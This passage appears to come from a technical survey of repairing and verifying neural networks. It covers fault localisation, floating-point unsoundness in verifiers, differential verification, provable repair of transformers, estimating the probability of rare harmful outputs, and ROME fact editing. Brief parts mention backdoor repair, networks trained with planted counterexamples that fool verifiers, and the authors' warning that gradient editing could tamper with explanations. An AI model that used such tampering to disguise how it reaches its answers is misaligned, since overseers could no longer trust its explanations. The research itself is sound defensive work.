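This comparison with random units is better evidence for a localisation method than a successful repair alone, because it tests whether the choice of units matters. For the two attacks, the repair's success depended almost entirely on that choice. Changing random units still removed over a third of the unfairness, so that fault was easier to correct from many places. If the random units came from the whole network, some of SHARPEN's advantage may be due to choosing the right layers rather than the right units within them.

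The number of units also matters. In a test on VGG13, 20 units gave the best balance between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy. With fewer units, the search could not adjust all the weights that had to change, and with more, it had extra weights to adjust and found worse solutions.

### Gradient and forward impact

FairFLRep, by Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), scores individual weights to find those that make a classifier less accurate for one group than another. It combines two measures. The first is the *gradient loss*, ∂L/∂w, which is how quickly the error L changes when the weight w changes. The second is the *forward impact*, which estimates how much the weight contributes to the output:

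forward impact = (w z + b) / (sum of the same quantity over all weights into that output unit) × ∂O/∂o.

Here z is the average output of the unit the weight comes from, b is the bias, o is the output unit's value, and O is the network's final output.

For three faulty inputs in the small example, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the two hidden units have average outputs of 1.2 and 0.233. If the error is the distance below -0.8, these are also the sizes of its gradients with respect to the two output weights in the last layer. The forward impacts are 1.24 and -0.24. The first unit's weight ranks higher on both measures, which agrees with the repair.

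A weight that matters for faulty inputs may matter just as much for correct ones, and changing it could break them. FairFLRep therefore compares four sets of people: those the network gets wrong and those it gets right, in the disadvantaged group (d) and in the favoured group (f). When the predicted label is itself the sensitive attribute, such as gender, each measure g leads to the score

W_wrong × g(wrong, d) / (1 + g(wrong, f)) - W_right × g(right, d) / (1 + g(right, f)).

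The factors W_wrong and W_right depend on how unevenly the errors are split between the groups. In one example by Openja and colleagues, a network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so W_wrong = 3 and W_right = 2. Suppose a weight has g = 0.6 for misclassified women, 0.2 for misclassified men, 0.3 for correctly classified women and 0.5 for correctly classified men. Its score is 3 × 0.6/1.2 - 2 × 0.3/1.5 = 1.1.

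FairFLRep selects the weights for which no other weight scores higher on both gradient loss and forward impact, then adjusts them with particle swarm optimisation. Openja and colleagues tested it on four image datasets and four tables of personal data. They report that it improved fairness more consistently than earlier methods while preserving accuracy, and that both the search for weights and the repair need to account for fairness.

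The method looks only at the last layer. Openja and colleagues say they chose that layer because it is most directly connected to the decision, and because scoring every weight in the network would take too long. Their results therefore support the choice of weights within the last layer, but do not show that the last layer is the best one to repair.

### Scores from linear relaxation

The scores described so far depend on the collected inputs. VeRe instead uses linear relaxation, so its scores account for a continuous range of values. As a simplified illustration on the small example, suppose a repair could hold one hidden unit at any value in its current range, and the aim is to raise the output's lower bound, which is -1 over [0.5, 1.5].

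- The first unit ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Holding it at 0.5 gives an output of -0.5 + ReLU(x - 1), and the lower bound rises to -0.5.
- The second unit ranges from 0 to 0.5. Holding it at 0.5 gives an output of -x + 0.5, which still falls to -1 at x = 1.5.

The first unit can raise the bound by 0.5 and the second can't raise it at all, so the first is the better candidate. This conclusion holds for the whole region, including inputs no one sampled. In a deep network, loose bounds could make an unimportant unit look important.

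Ma and colleagues describe VeRe as more precise than other localisation methods when few faulty inputs are available, but it needs additional clean data for the repair and does not guarantee the result. A score that covers a region helps to choose the units but does not prove that the new weights satisfy the property there.

| Method | What it measures | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| VeRe | How much a unit could improve the output | Continuous range of values |
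| DeepProv | Differences in activity between normal and attacked inputs | Samples |
| CARE | Effect of setting a unit's output | Samples |
| SHARPEN | Change in Shapley values | Samples and, for backdoors, a clean network |
| FairFLRep | Gradient loss and forward impact | Samples, last layer only |

### Units with a single job

All these methods work best when a few units cause the fault and do little else. If every unit had a single job, changing one would affect fewer unrelated outputs, but an engineer would still have to find the right one. The first unit in the small example only passes on x, yet both the correct and the faulty outputs depend on it. A fault can also be spread over many units that each have one job.

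### Choosing in practice

For a network with few layers, repairing each one and comparing the results is more reliable than any of these scores. The repairs are independent, so they can run at the same time. PRDNN took 4 minutes to repair every layer of SqueezeNet in parallel for 100 photographs, and 18 minutes for 400. For all 752, the parallel runs took 1 hour and 26 minutes. In a larger network, scores can reduce the number of places to try, preferably with random units included for comparison. In both cases, the engineer should choose the place using one set of held-out inputs and measure the drawdown on another.

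## Checking the repaired network

A repair can go wrong even when the tool reports success. The tool may contain a bug, the deployed network may round its arithmetic differently, or the repair may have damaged behaviour that the property doesn't cover. An engineer can run these checks in order:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Prove the original property again on the exported network | Errors in the repair tool, the export or the rewritten property |
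| Account for the precision and order of the arithmetic | A proof that holds only in exact arithmetic |
| Use an unrelated verifier or a proof checker | A bug in the verifier |
| Test new inputs similar to the repaired ones | A repair that works only on the inputs it used |
| Test unrelated inputs | Lost accuracy elsewhere |
| Bound the difference between the old and new networks | Changes that fall between the test inputs |

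### Proving the property again

The verifier should check the file that will go into the product against the property as the engineers first wrote it. PRDNN's repair of an ACAS Xu network satisfied a stricter version of property 8 on ten slices of the property's input box, but 290 known counterexamples remained elsewhere in it. A verifier that searched the whole box would have rejected the network. For networks this small, the check is usually quick.

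Repairs that make the smallest possible change need particular care, because they often leave an output exactly on its limit. PRDNN's repair of the small example network gives

y = -0.8x + ReLU(x - 1),

and rounding the weight 0.8 can push the output at x = 1 just past the limit of -0.8. The verdict then depends on how the checking program stores the limit. In single precision, the output and the limit both become about -0.800000012, and the network passes. If the program stores the limit in double precision, the network fails.

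Verification competitions used to accept counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly inside the region and ran every counterexample through the same software. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool still got its points, but its answer did not count against tools that had proved the property. This could happen with a network whose lowest output is -0.79995 when the limit is -0.8.

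### When rounding breaks a proof

Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so computing 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 from left to right gives 0. The result is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the program subtracts 2^24 before adding 1.

The order of additions in a network depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can vary from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound the exact-arithmetic network and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. They tested verifiers, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, on networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every verifier wrongly declared some of these networks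 safe. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network doesn't use it.

Jia and Rinard (2020) studied an earlier case, involving a pretrained network, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results, and showed that rounding errors had made such results wrong.

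If a device always performs the same operations in a known order, interval arithmetic that follows this order and the device's precision and rounding rules gives bounds that contain the deployed network's output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. It therefore makes sense to settle on the hardware, software version and precision before the final proof, and to leave a margin between the outputs and their limits.

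### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every problem in a set about vision transformers. No other tool had found a counterexample, so nothing contradicted the result at first. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

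Zhou and colleagues therefore built test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but to resist attacks everywhere else. Strong attacks failed to find 206 of these planted counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs. Any verifier that reports a proof on one of the 206 problems is wrong.

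Three well-known verifiers have reported false properties as proved: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. One network with an average-pooling layer had nine problems, each with a planted counterexample. When they split units, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all nine. When they split inputs, α,β-CROWN "proved" six and NeuralSAT "proved" three. Both tools used the same library to compute bounds, and it wrongly assumed that the step between pooling windows always equals the width of a window. The developers have since fixed this. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

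The yearly competition now includes problems of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues note that every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 edition had a counterexample. The 2026 edition also had a set of 100 problems made from logical formulas, half of them satisfiable and half not.

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The other five tools had none, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample.

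### Proofs that another program can check

Running the network on a counterexample is enough to check it. Some verifiers also make a "proved" answer checkable by recording the cases they covered and why each one is impossible.

Suppose a verifier has to show that the repaired example network never exceeds -0.3 on [0.5, 1.5]. It assumes that y ≥ -0.3 for some x and considers both states of the second unit:

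- If the unit is off, y + 0.8x = 0. Adding y ≥ -0.3 to 0.8 times x ≥ 0.5 gives y + 0.8x ≥ 0.1, a contradiction.
- If the unit is on, y - 0.2x = -1. Adding y ≥ -0.3 to 0.2 times -x ≥ -1.5 gives y - 0.2x ≥ -0.6, also a contradiction.

The recorded proof consists of the split and the multipliers, 0.8 and 0.2. The checker only has to confirm that the split covers all cases and do the additions. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that this is much simpler than searching for the proof and requires no division. If a rounding error led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the additions produce no contradiction and the user gets a warning.

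Such proofs can be very long because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. The same paper notes that a method for always producing short proofs would settle a major open question by showing that NP equals coNP. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

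The checker can also contain errors. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, the same source of error it is supposed to catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves the mathematics behind it. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets users trade reliability for speed, for example by accepting parts of a proof unchecked.

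Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, go further and write the proofs in a standard format so that an independent program can check them. They report valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Another approach is to verify a tool's bounding rules once, for every possible network. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automates this verification, which experts otherwise do with pen and paper.

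Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so the engineer still has to account for rounding in the deployed network.

### How the test set changes the verdict

Generalisation and drawdown depend on which inputs the tester counts as similar to the repaired ones and which as unrelated. Tao and colleagues require both test sets to be separate from the repair set, but the tester still has a lot of choice over what goes in them.

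The three repairs of the small example network on [0.5, 1.5] show how much the choice matters. This table gives the share of correct outputs for inputs outside that region:

| Test inputs | Correct output | Original | PRDNN | REASSURE | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 | -0.8 to -0.4 | 0% | 100% | about 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 to 3 | within 0.1 of -1 | 100% | 0% | about 100% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 | -0.8 to -0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

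If the fault extends beyond the region, the top row measures generalisation, and PRDNN and APRNN look perfect while REASSURE looks useless. If the original output was correct outside the region, the same inputs measure drawdown, as in the middle row, and the ranking is reversed. Testing on inputs from 3 to 6 instead gives different results for PRDNN and APRNN, because PRDNN's output keeps rising with x.

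Published results show the same sensitivity. Chi and colleagues repaired a digit classifier on 50 images with several methods. APRNN's repair scored 47% on their generalisation set but withstood only 2% of new attacks. PRDNN's repair scored 44% and withstood none. Some tests of generalisation are also easier than others. Tao and Thakur tested their photograph-classification repairs on the same photographs with different amounts of fog, which is probably easier than a test on new photographs.

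Drawdown can also hide damage. If a repair corrects a network's output on 100 test images and breaks it on 100 others, the drawdown is zero, so it is better to report both numbers. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* describes a method that limits the repair to a few weights to try to preserve the network's behavior on inputs it already handles correctly.

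Small test sets make the figures less certain. The drawdown test for SqueezeNet used about 500 photographs, so the 1.1 percentage point drop reported after 200 repairs is a net loss of only five or six correctly classified photographs.

### Small weight changes with large effects

Many repair methods minimise the change to the weights, partly to limit drawdown. But the effect of a weight change depends on the input and on the rest of the network. In the small example, lowering one weight by 0.2 changes the output by 0.2x, which is 0.1 at x = 0.5, 0.6 at x = 3 and 20 at x = 100.

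Depth can magnify the effect. In the earlier ten-layer example, made of copies of

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) - 4 ReLU(x - 0.5),

the output zigzags between 0 and 1, with 1,024 pieces for x from 0 to 1. Adding 1/1,024, or about 0.001, to both biases in the first layer shifts this zigzag by exactly one piece. For every x from 0 to 1,023/1,024, an output of v becomes 1 - v, so every 0 turns into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

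Conversely, a large weight change may have no effect. Doubling the weight and bias into a ReLU and halving the weight out of it leaves the function unchanged. The size of a weight change is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the network's behaviour has changed, and comparing the outputs directly is safer.

### Comparing the old and new networks over a region

*Differential verification* bounds the difference between two networks on every input in a region. Bounding each network separately and subtracting loses too much information. On [0.5, 1.5], the repaired example network's output minus the original's is 0.2x, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The repaired network's exact range is [-0.8, -0.4] and the original's is [-1, -0.5], so from the ranges alone, the difference could be anywhere from -0.3 to 0.6.

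A differential method finds this tighter range by following the difference through the layers. Suppose v and v' are the old and new values entering a layer, W and W' are the weights, and b and b' are the biases. The difference between the new and old sums is

W'(v' - v) + (W' - W)v + (b' - b).

If a repair changes only one layer, v' - v is zero up to that layer, and W' - W and b' - b are zero after it. At a ReLU, the difference passes through unchanged if the unit is on in both networks and becomes zero if it is off in both. If the unit is on in only one network, the difference after the ReLU lies between zero and the difference before it.

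Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built this idea into a tool called VeryDiff. The tool uses *zonotopes*, which represent each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables between -1 and 1. It keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. If the bounds are too loose, it halves the input region. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows the advantage of tracking the difference when two networks are identical. The difference stays at zero, whereas separate bounds cannot show that the networks are equal.

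The comparison can ask several questions:

- *ε-equivalence* requires the outputs to differ by less than ε.
- *Top-1 equivalence* requires both networks to choose the same class.
- *δ-Top-1 equivalence* requires this only where the old network's confidence is at least δ.

Two classifiers can be ε-equivalent and still choose different classes when the top two scores are almost tied, because a slight change can reverse their order. The old network may have such a near-tie somewhere in the region, so bounds on the difference between the networks' outputs don't help to prove top-1 equivalence.

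A confidence threshold removes these near-ties. If the old network's confidence is at least δ, its top class leads every other class by at least ln(δ/(1 - δ)), which is 2.2 for δ = 90%. If the new network reduces this lead by less than 2.2 everywhere, it predicts the same class on all those inputs.

Teuber and colleagues compared networks with *pruned* versions, which had some of their weights removed to save computation. Some of the pruned networks were also trained further.

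| Networks | Question | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| Digit classifiers | ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
| Particle-jet classifiers | δ-Top-1 equivalence | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

The speedup for digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on one preparatory step. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples for digits, 110 compared with 62. The particle-jet classifiers are for an experiment at CERN, where networks have to be very fast. For three of these classifiers, both tools could prove agreement only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident, which is almost no guarantee.

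These tests did not involve repaired networks, and the advantage may shrink as the weights of the two networks differ more. The method also assumes that both networks have the same number of layers, so it suits APRNN, PREPARED and ProRepair, which keep the original architecture, better than REASSURE, which adds patches.

A repair is supposed to change the faulty outputs, so a comparison of the original and repaired networks should leave out the inputs that produced them. A confidence threshold alone does not exclude all of these inputs. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, SqueezeNet labelled a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

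### Why figures from different papers do not compare

Most published comparisons of repair methods come from the developers of one of the methods. *AIREPAIR* (2022) presents a common platform for running different repair tools on the same model, and uses it to compare three of them on popular datasets. *Repairing DNN Architecture Are We There Yet* evaluates techniques for correcting mistakes in a network's design. These techniques did about as well as a random baseline and sometimes worse, and none could fix the larger and more complicated models. Weight repair is a different task, but this result is a good reason to include a random baseline there too.

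Without a shared protocol, even figures with the same name can measure different things. For backdoors, Sun and colleagues count the triggered images that get the attacker's label, while the ProRepair tests count those that get the correct one. If a repaired network labels 10 of 50 triggered images correctly and gives the other 40 wrong labels that aren't the attacker's, it scores a perfect 0% for attack success but only 20% for correct labels.

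The 91% reduction in unfairness by race that Sun and colleagues report also can't be ranked against ProF's 96%, because the two use different definitions of fairness. Sun and colleagues measure how far the distribution of decisions differs between groups, whereas ProF is designed to give similar individuals the same decision. A network that approves the same share of men and women can still treat two similar people differently.

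PRDNN's drawdown depends heavily on which layer it repairs, so a comparison that tries only one layer can make PRDNN look much better or worse than it is. A fair comparison would give every method the same faulty network, repair inputs, test sets and computing time, and the same opportunity to choose its settings.

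## Transformers and language models

Methods that list linear pieces need a network that has such pieces and inputs that vary continuously, such as pixels or distances. The *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, has no linear pieces, and text does not vary continuously. Output bounds and sampling still work on transformers. Linear programs that change only the last layer also work, and the main provable repairs of transformers so far rely on them.

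### Why attention is not piecewise linear

A transformer divides its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words in a text and small patches in an image. It represents each token by a vector, and its *attention* layers let every token take in information from the others. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is

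sum over j of a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / (sum over m of exp(q_i · k_m / √d))

and d is the length of the key vectors. The queries and keys both depend on the input, so multiplying them already gives a quadratic function. The exponential then bends it further, and the result multiplies the values, which depend on the input too.

Take two tokens represented by the single numbers x and 0, and set all the weights to 1. The output for the first token is

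x / (1 + exp(-x²)),

which is 0 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 1 and 1.96 at x = 2. A straight line between the two ends would pass through 0.98 at x = 1. The graph curves everywhere instead of bending at a few points, so there are no key points that could settle a whole region. PRDNN has no pieces to list, and APRNN cannot fit a region inside a single piece.

The last layer, however, is usually a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. For any fixed input, a linear program can therefore still choose new weights for this layer, even if the earlier layers compute curved functions.

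### What to use as a region for text

A language model stores each token as a number in a list. A box around token 500 would contain tokens 499 and 501, which may have nothing to do with it. Researchers therefore use other kinds of region:

| Region | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Small ball around a sentence's embeddings | All vectors close to those of the sentence | Most rewordings |
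| Allowed substitutions | Every combination of the listed synonyms | Added words and new word orders |
| List of prompts | Those prompts | Everything else |
| Distribution over prompts | Prompts weighted by how likely they are | Guarantees for individual prompts |

An *embedding* is the vector that represents a token when it enters the network. Embeddings can vary continuously, so a verifier can compute bounds over a ball around one. However, almost every point in the ball is a vector that no text produces, and a very small ball may contain no other sentence. Word substitutions stay closer to real language, but a 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

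The required output is also hard to write down. Tao and Thakur give chatbot safety properties as an example of requirements that may be difficult or impossible to define formally. A second model can judge the output instead. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests counting a model's code as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains bugs. A result would then apply to GPT-4's answers, which may be wrong.

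### Three provable repairs and the inputs they cover

| Method | Network | Layer edited | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRoViT | Vision transformers with about 86 to 307 million parameters | Last | The labels of up to 10,000 listed images |
| PREPARED | 12-layer BERT | Last | The labels of all points in small boxes around 66 or 26 sentences |
| ProGrad | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (1.7 billion) | Last | Explanations of the answers to 100 or 200 listed sentences |

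Only the BERT repair is guaranteed across regions of inputs. The other two guarantees cover finite lists of inputs, so they don't extend to a slightly changed version of a listed image or sentence.

### PRoViT: thousands of images at once

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, presents PRoViT, which corrects misclassified images by changing the last layer. Earlier methods could do this with a linear program, but the program was too big. The last layer of ViT-L/32, one of the networks repaired in the paper, turns 1,024 features into scores for 1,000 classes, so it has about a million weights and biases. Each image adds 999 inequalities to the program.

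PRoViT changes only the weights for classes that appear in the repair set. For 2,000 images from four classes, this reduces the problem from about a million unknowns and two million inequalities to 4,100 unknowns and 8,000 inequalities. PRoViT also requires the correct class's new score to exceed the highest score any class had before the repair, so that no unedited class can outscore it.

This condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the correct class scores 5, another class in the repair set scores 6, and all others score below 4. Lowering the 6 to 4.5 would correct the classification, but PRoViT requires raising the 5 above 6. It can therefore fail to find a repair that exists, though it succeeded in all the reported tests.

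On ViT-B/16, the smaller program repaired 700 images in 261 seconds, while the standard one took almost eight hours. The standard program ran out of memory with more images, but PRoViT repaired 2,000 in 24 minutes.

Nawas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the last layer until every image was right, and a combination in which one round of fine-tuning comes before the linear program. The images showed objects in fog, frost, snow or bright light. These are the results for ViT-L/32:

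| Method | Drawdown, 2,000 images | Generalisation, 2,000 images | Drawdown, 10,000 images | Generalisation, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.01 points | 43.8 points | 0.02 points | 31.7 points |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.22 points | 53.4 points | 3.24 points | 36.2 points |
| Both | 0.08 points | 49.1 points | 0.74 points | 37.8 points |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 76.8 points | 24.7 points | no result | no result |

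Fine-tuning all the layers reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs to 0.2%. With 10,000 images, fine-tuning had not finished after five and a half hours.

The 2,000 images are versions of 20 photographs, with different weather, severity and rotation. The generalisation test used other photographs, but only from the repaired classes. If a repair made the network call more foggy objects "traffic light", the score for foggy traffic lights would rise. The results would not show the harm to foggy objects from the other 996 classes, because the drawdown test used ordinary photographs.

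Nawas and colleagues conclude that repairing the last layer suits vision transformers better than older image classifiers. When they repaired ResNet152 on 2,000 images, drawdown was 11.3 points with the linear program and 77.9 points with fine-tuning of the last layer. The evidence from VGG19 is weaker, because drawdown was 56 points with fine-tuning of the last layer but only 1 point with the linear program. They leave the reason for the difference between architectures to future work.

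### BERT: small boxes around sentences

Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to repair a version of BERT that classifies sentences as positive or negative. DeepT, a verifier for transformers, bounded the features entering the last layer, and PREPARED's linear program then computed new weights for that layer. The regions were boxes that let each embedding coordinate change by up to 0.0001 or 0.0005. Distances this small don't make sense for the tokens themselves.

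| Size of change | Proved before | PREPARED | APRNN | Loop with DL2 | Accuracy after PREPARED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60 of 66 | 66 | 61 | 52 | 83.5% |
| 0.0005 | 24 or 25 of 26 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 82.4% |

The original accuracy was 84.1%. The DL2 loop, which alternates training with verification, ended with fewer proofs than before, as did APRNN with the larger boxes.

PREPARED reached 100% in both tests, but it had little to repair, because the tests used sentences that DeepT could handle and most already had a proof. In the harder test, the edit let DeepT prove one or two more sentences robust and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Because DeepT is incomplete, a sentence without a proof may already have been robust. Some of the gains may therefore come from making the network easier to verify rather than from correcting a fault.

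### ProGrad: constraints on explanations

Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, constrain a network's gradients instead of its outputs. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each input. If the last layer computes y = w · h(x), where h(x) is the list of features, then

gradient of y = (gradient of h)ᵀ w.

At a fixed input, the gradient of h is known, so the gradient of y is linear in the weights w. A linear program can then find the smallest change to w that satisfies the constraints.

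Satisfying a constraint on the gradient does not correct the output. In the small example network, y = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1), the slope at x = 1.5 is 0. If we require the slope to be at most -0.5, one of the smallest repairs halves the second unit's output weight. The output at x = 1.5 then falls from -1 to -1.25, further from the range of -0.8 to -0.4 that earlier examples required.

ProGrad edited two language models so that each model's integrated gradients for sentences it misclassified came close to those of a larger, 8-billion-parameter model that classified the same sentences correctly. It satisfied all of these constraints in about 10 minutes for Llama and 30 minutes for Qwen. The best fine-tuning run satisfied 67% of them.

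| Model and sentences edited | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 100 | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 200 | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 3, 100 | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3, 200 | 85.9% | 88.1% |

One fine-tuned version of Qwen reached 89.2% accuracy, but all the other fine-tuned models ended close to 50%, no better than guessing. These results make fine-tuning look less accurate than it could be, because Tao and Thakur selected the runs that satisfied the most constraints rather than the most accurate runs.

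The guarantee covers an approximation of integrated gradients based on 25 points between each sentence and a neutral baseline. It does not cover the exact integral or the model's answer. A matching explanation also does not mean that the small model now reaches its answer in the same way as the large one, since the repair changes only the last layer. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the method to tamper with a network's explanations.

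### Estimating the probability of a rare output

For most questions about language models, there is no proof over a region. An alternative is to choose a distribution D of prompts and estimate

P(M(x) has the unwanted property), for x drawn from D,

where M is the model. Ordinary sampling fails when this probability is far below one in the number of samples. Wu and Hilton studied the problem in transformers with one, two and four layers. The unwanted event was that a particular token became the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion, and gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words.

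*Importance sampling* draws prompts from another distribution, q, that produces the event more often, and corrects for the change. If prompt x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each sampled prompt that causes the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is then correct on average, as long as q can produce every prompt that causes the event.

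Suppose a network takes inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 and fails only in a gap of width 0.000008 around x = 1. If we sample 65,000 inputs at random from the whole range, we expect 0.5 failures on average. If we sample them only between 0.99 and 1.01, we expect 26, and weighting each by 0.02, the fraction of the range we sampled, gives the right estimate of the failure rate. But if we sample only between 1.2 and 1.3, we find no failures and estimate a rate of zero.

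Wu and Hilton used two methods that rely on gradients to decide where to search. The first adjusts the probability of each token in the prompt separately. The second repeatedly replaces one token in a prompt, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

The second approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the event. It splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. This produces 4.3 billion combinations from 65,000 prompts. Suppose an event requires two conditions that each hold for one prompt in 1,000. The sample contains about 65 examples of each condition but probably none of both together. The combinations give an estimate of one in a million,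 which is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation in these tests, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still argue for activation extrapolation because some events are too hard to find by searching. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

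### How the scoring changes the winner

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q - ln(p/q) - 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. The formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gives. Each method's estimates were therefore adjusted with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

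In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. They introduced a score that accepts zeros and repeated the tests without the adjustment. Importance sampling then did worse than activation extrapolation, which tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

GA-AMLS estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones and keeps those in which the target token is closest to being the model's top prediction. It copies these, moves the copies slightly at random, and selects again with a higher threshold. If a tenth are kept each time and the target token is the top prediction after six rounds, the estimate is one in a million.

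When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS did better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better because it mostly overestimated. GA-AMLS also depends on how well the fitted distribution matches real activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor match.

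Both studies examine single-token predictions in tiny models. The harmful outputs that developers worry about are usually long texts or series of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues for estimating how often one fixed prompt leads to a harmful text. The method samples from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers, then reweights the results.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developers can test. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model produces an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability found grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate it. Their forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they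 had tested. Like other estimates from samples, these forecasts do not cover deliberate attacks.

### Editing a stored fact

Companies change their chief executives, and a language model's answers go out of date. *Model editing* tries to change one such fact without retraining. ROME, the best-known method, first locates a layer by *causal tracing*:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The chief executive of Acme is" and record its activations.
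2. Add noise to the embeddings of "Acme", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring one recorded activation at a time, and note where this brings the answer back.

ROME then treats a weight matrix W in the chosen layer as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value Wk, which represents what the model knows about it. To store a new value v for the key k, it changes W to

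W' = W + (v - Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), with u = C⁻¹k,

where C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys in a sample of text. Multiplying W' by k gives exactly v. For any other key m, the output moves by (v - Wk) times uᵀm/uᵀk. If this ratio is 0.3, an unrelated subject receives 30% of the change. The matrix C keeps such effects small on average, but nothing guarantees that they are small for a particular subject.

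Nawas and colleagues note that ROME can change only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. Both require facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, and neither provides a proof that the model will give the new answer when the question is worded differently.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the first step by comparing how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. Tracing had some predictive value in one variant of the task, but still much less than the choice of layer.

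The small example network shows how this can happen. Measuring causal effects pointed to the first unit as the cause of the fault, but APRNN repaired the network by changing only the second unit's bias. A later part of a network can override an error that began elsewhere.

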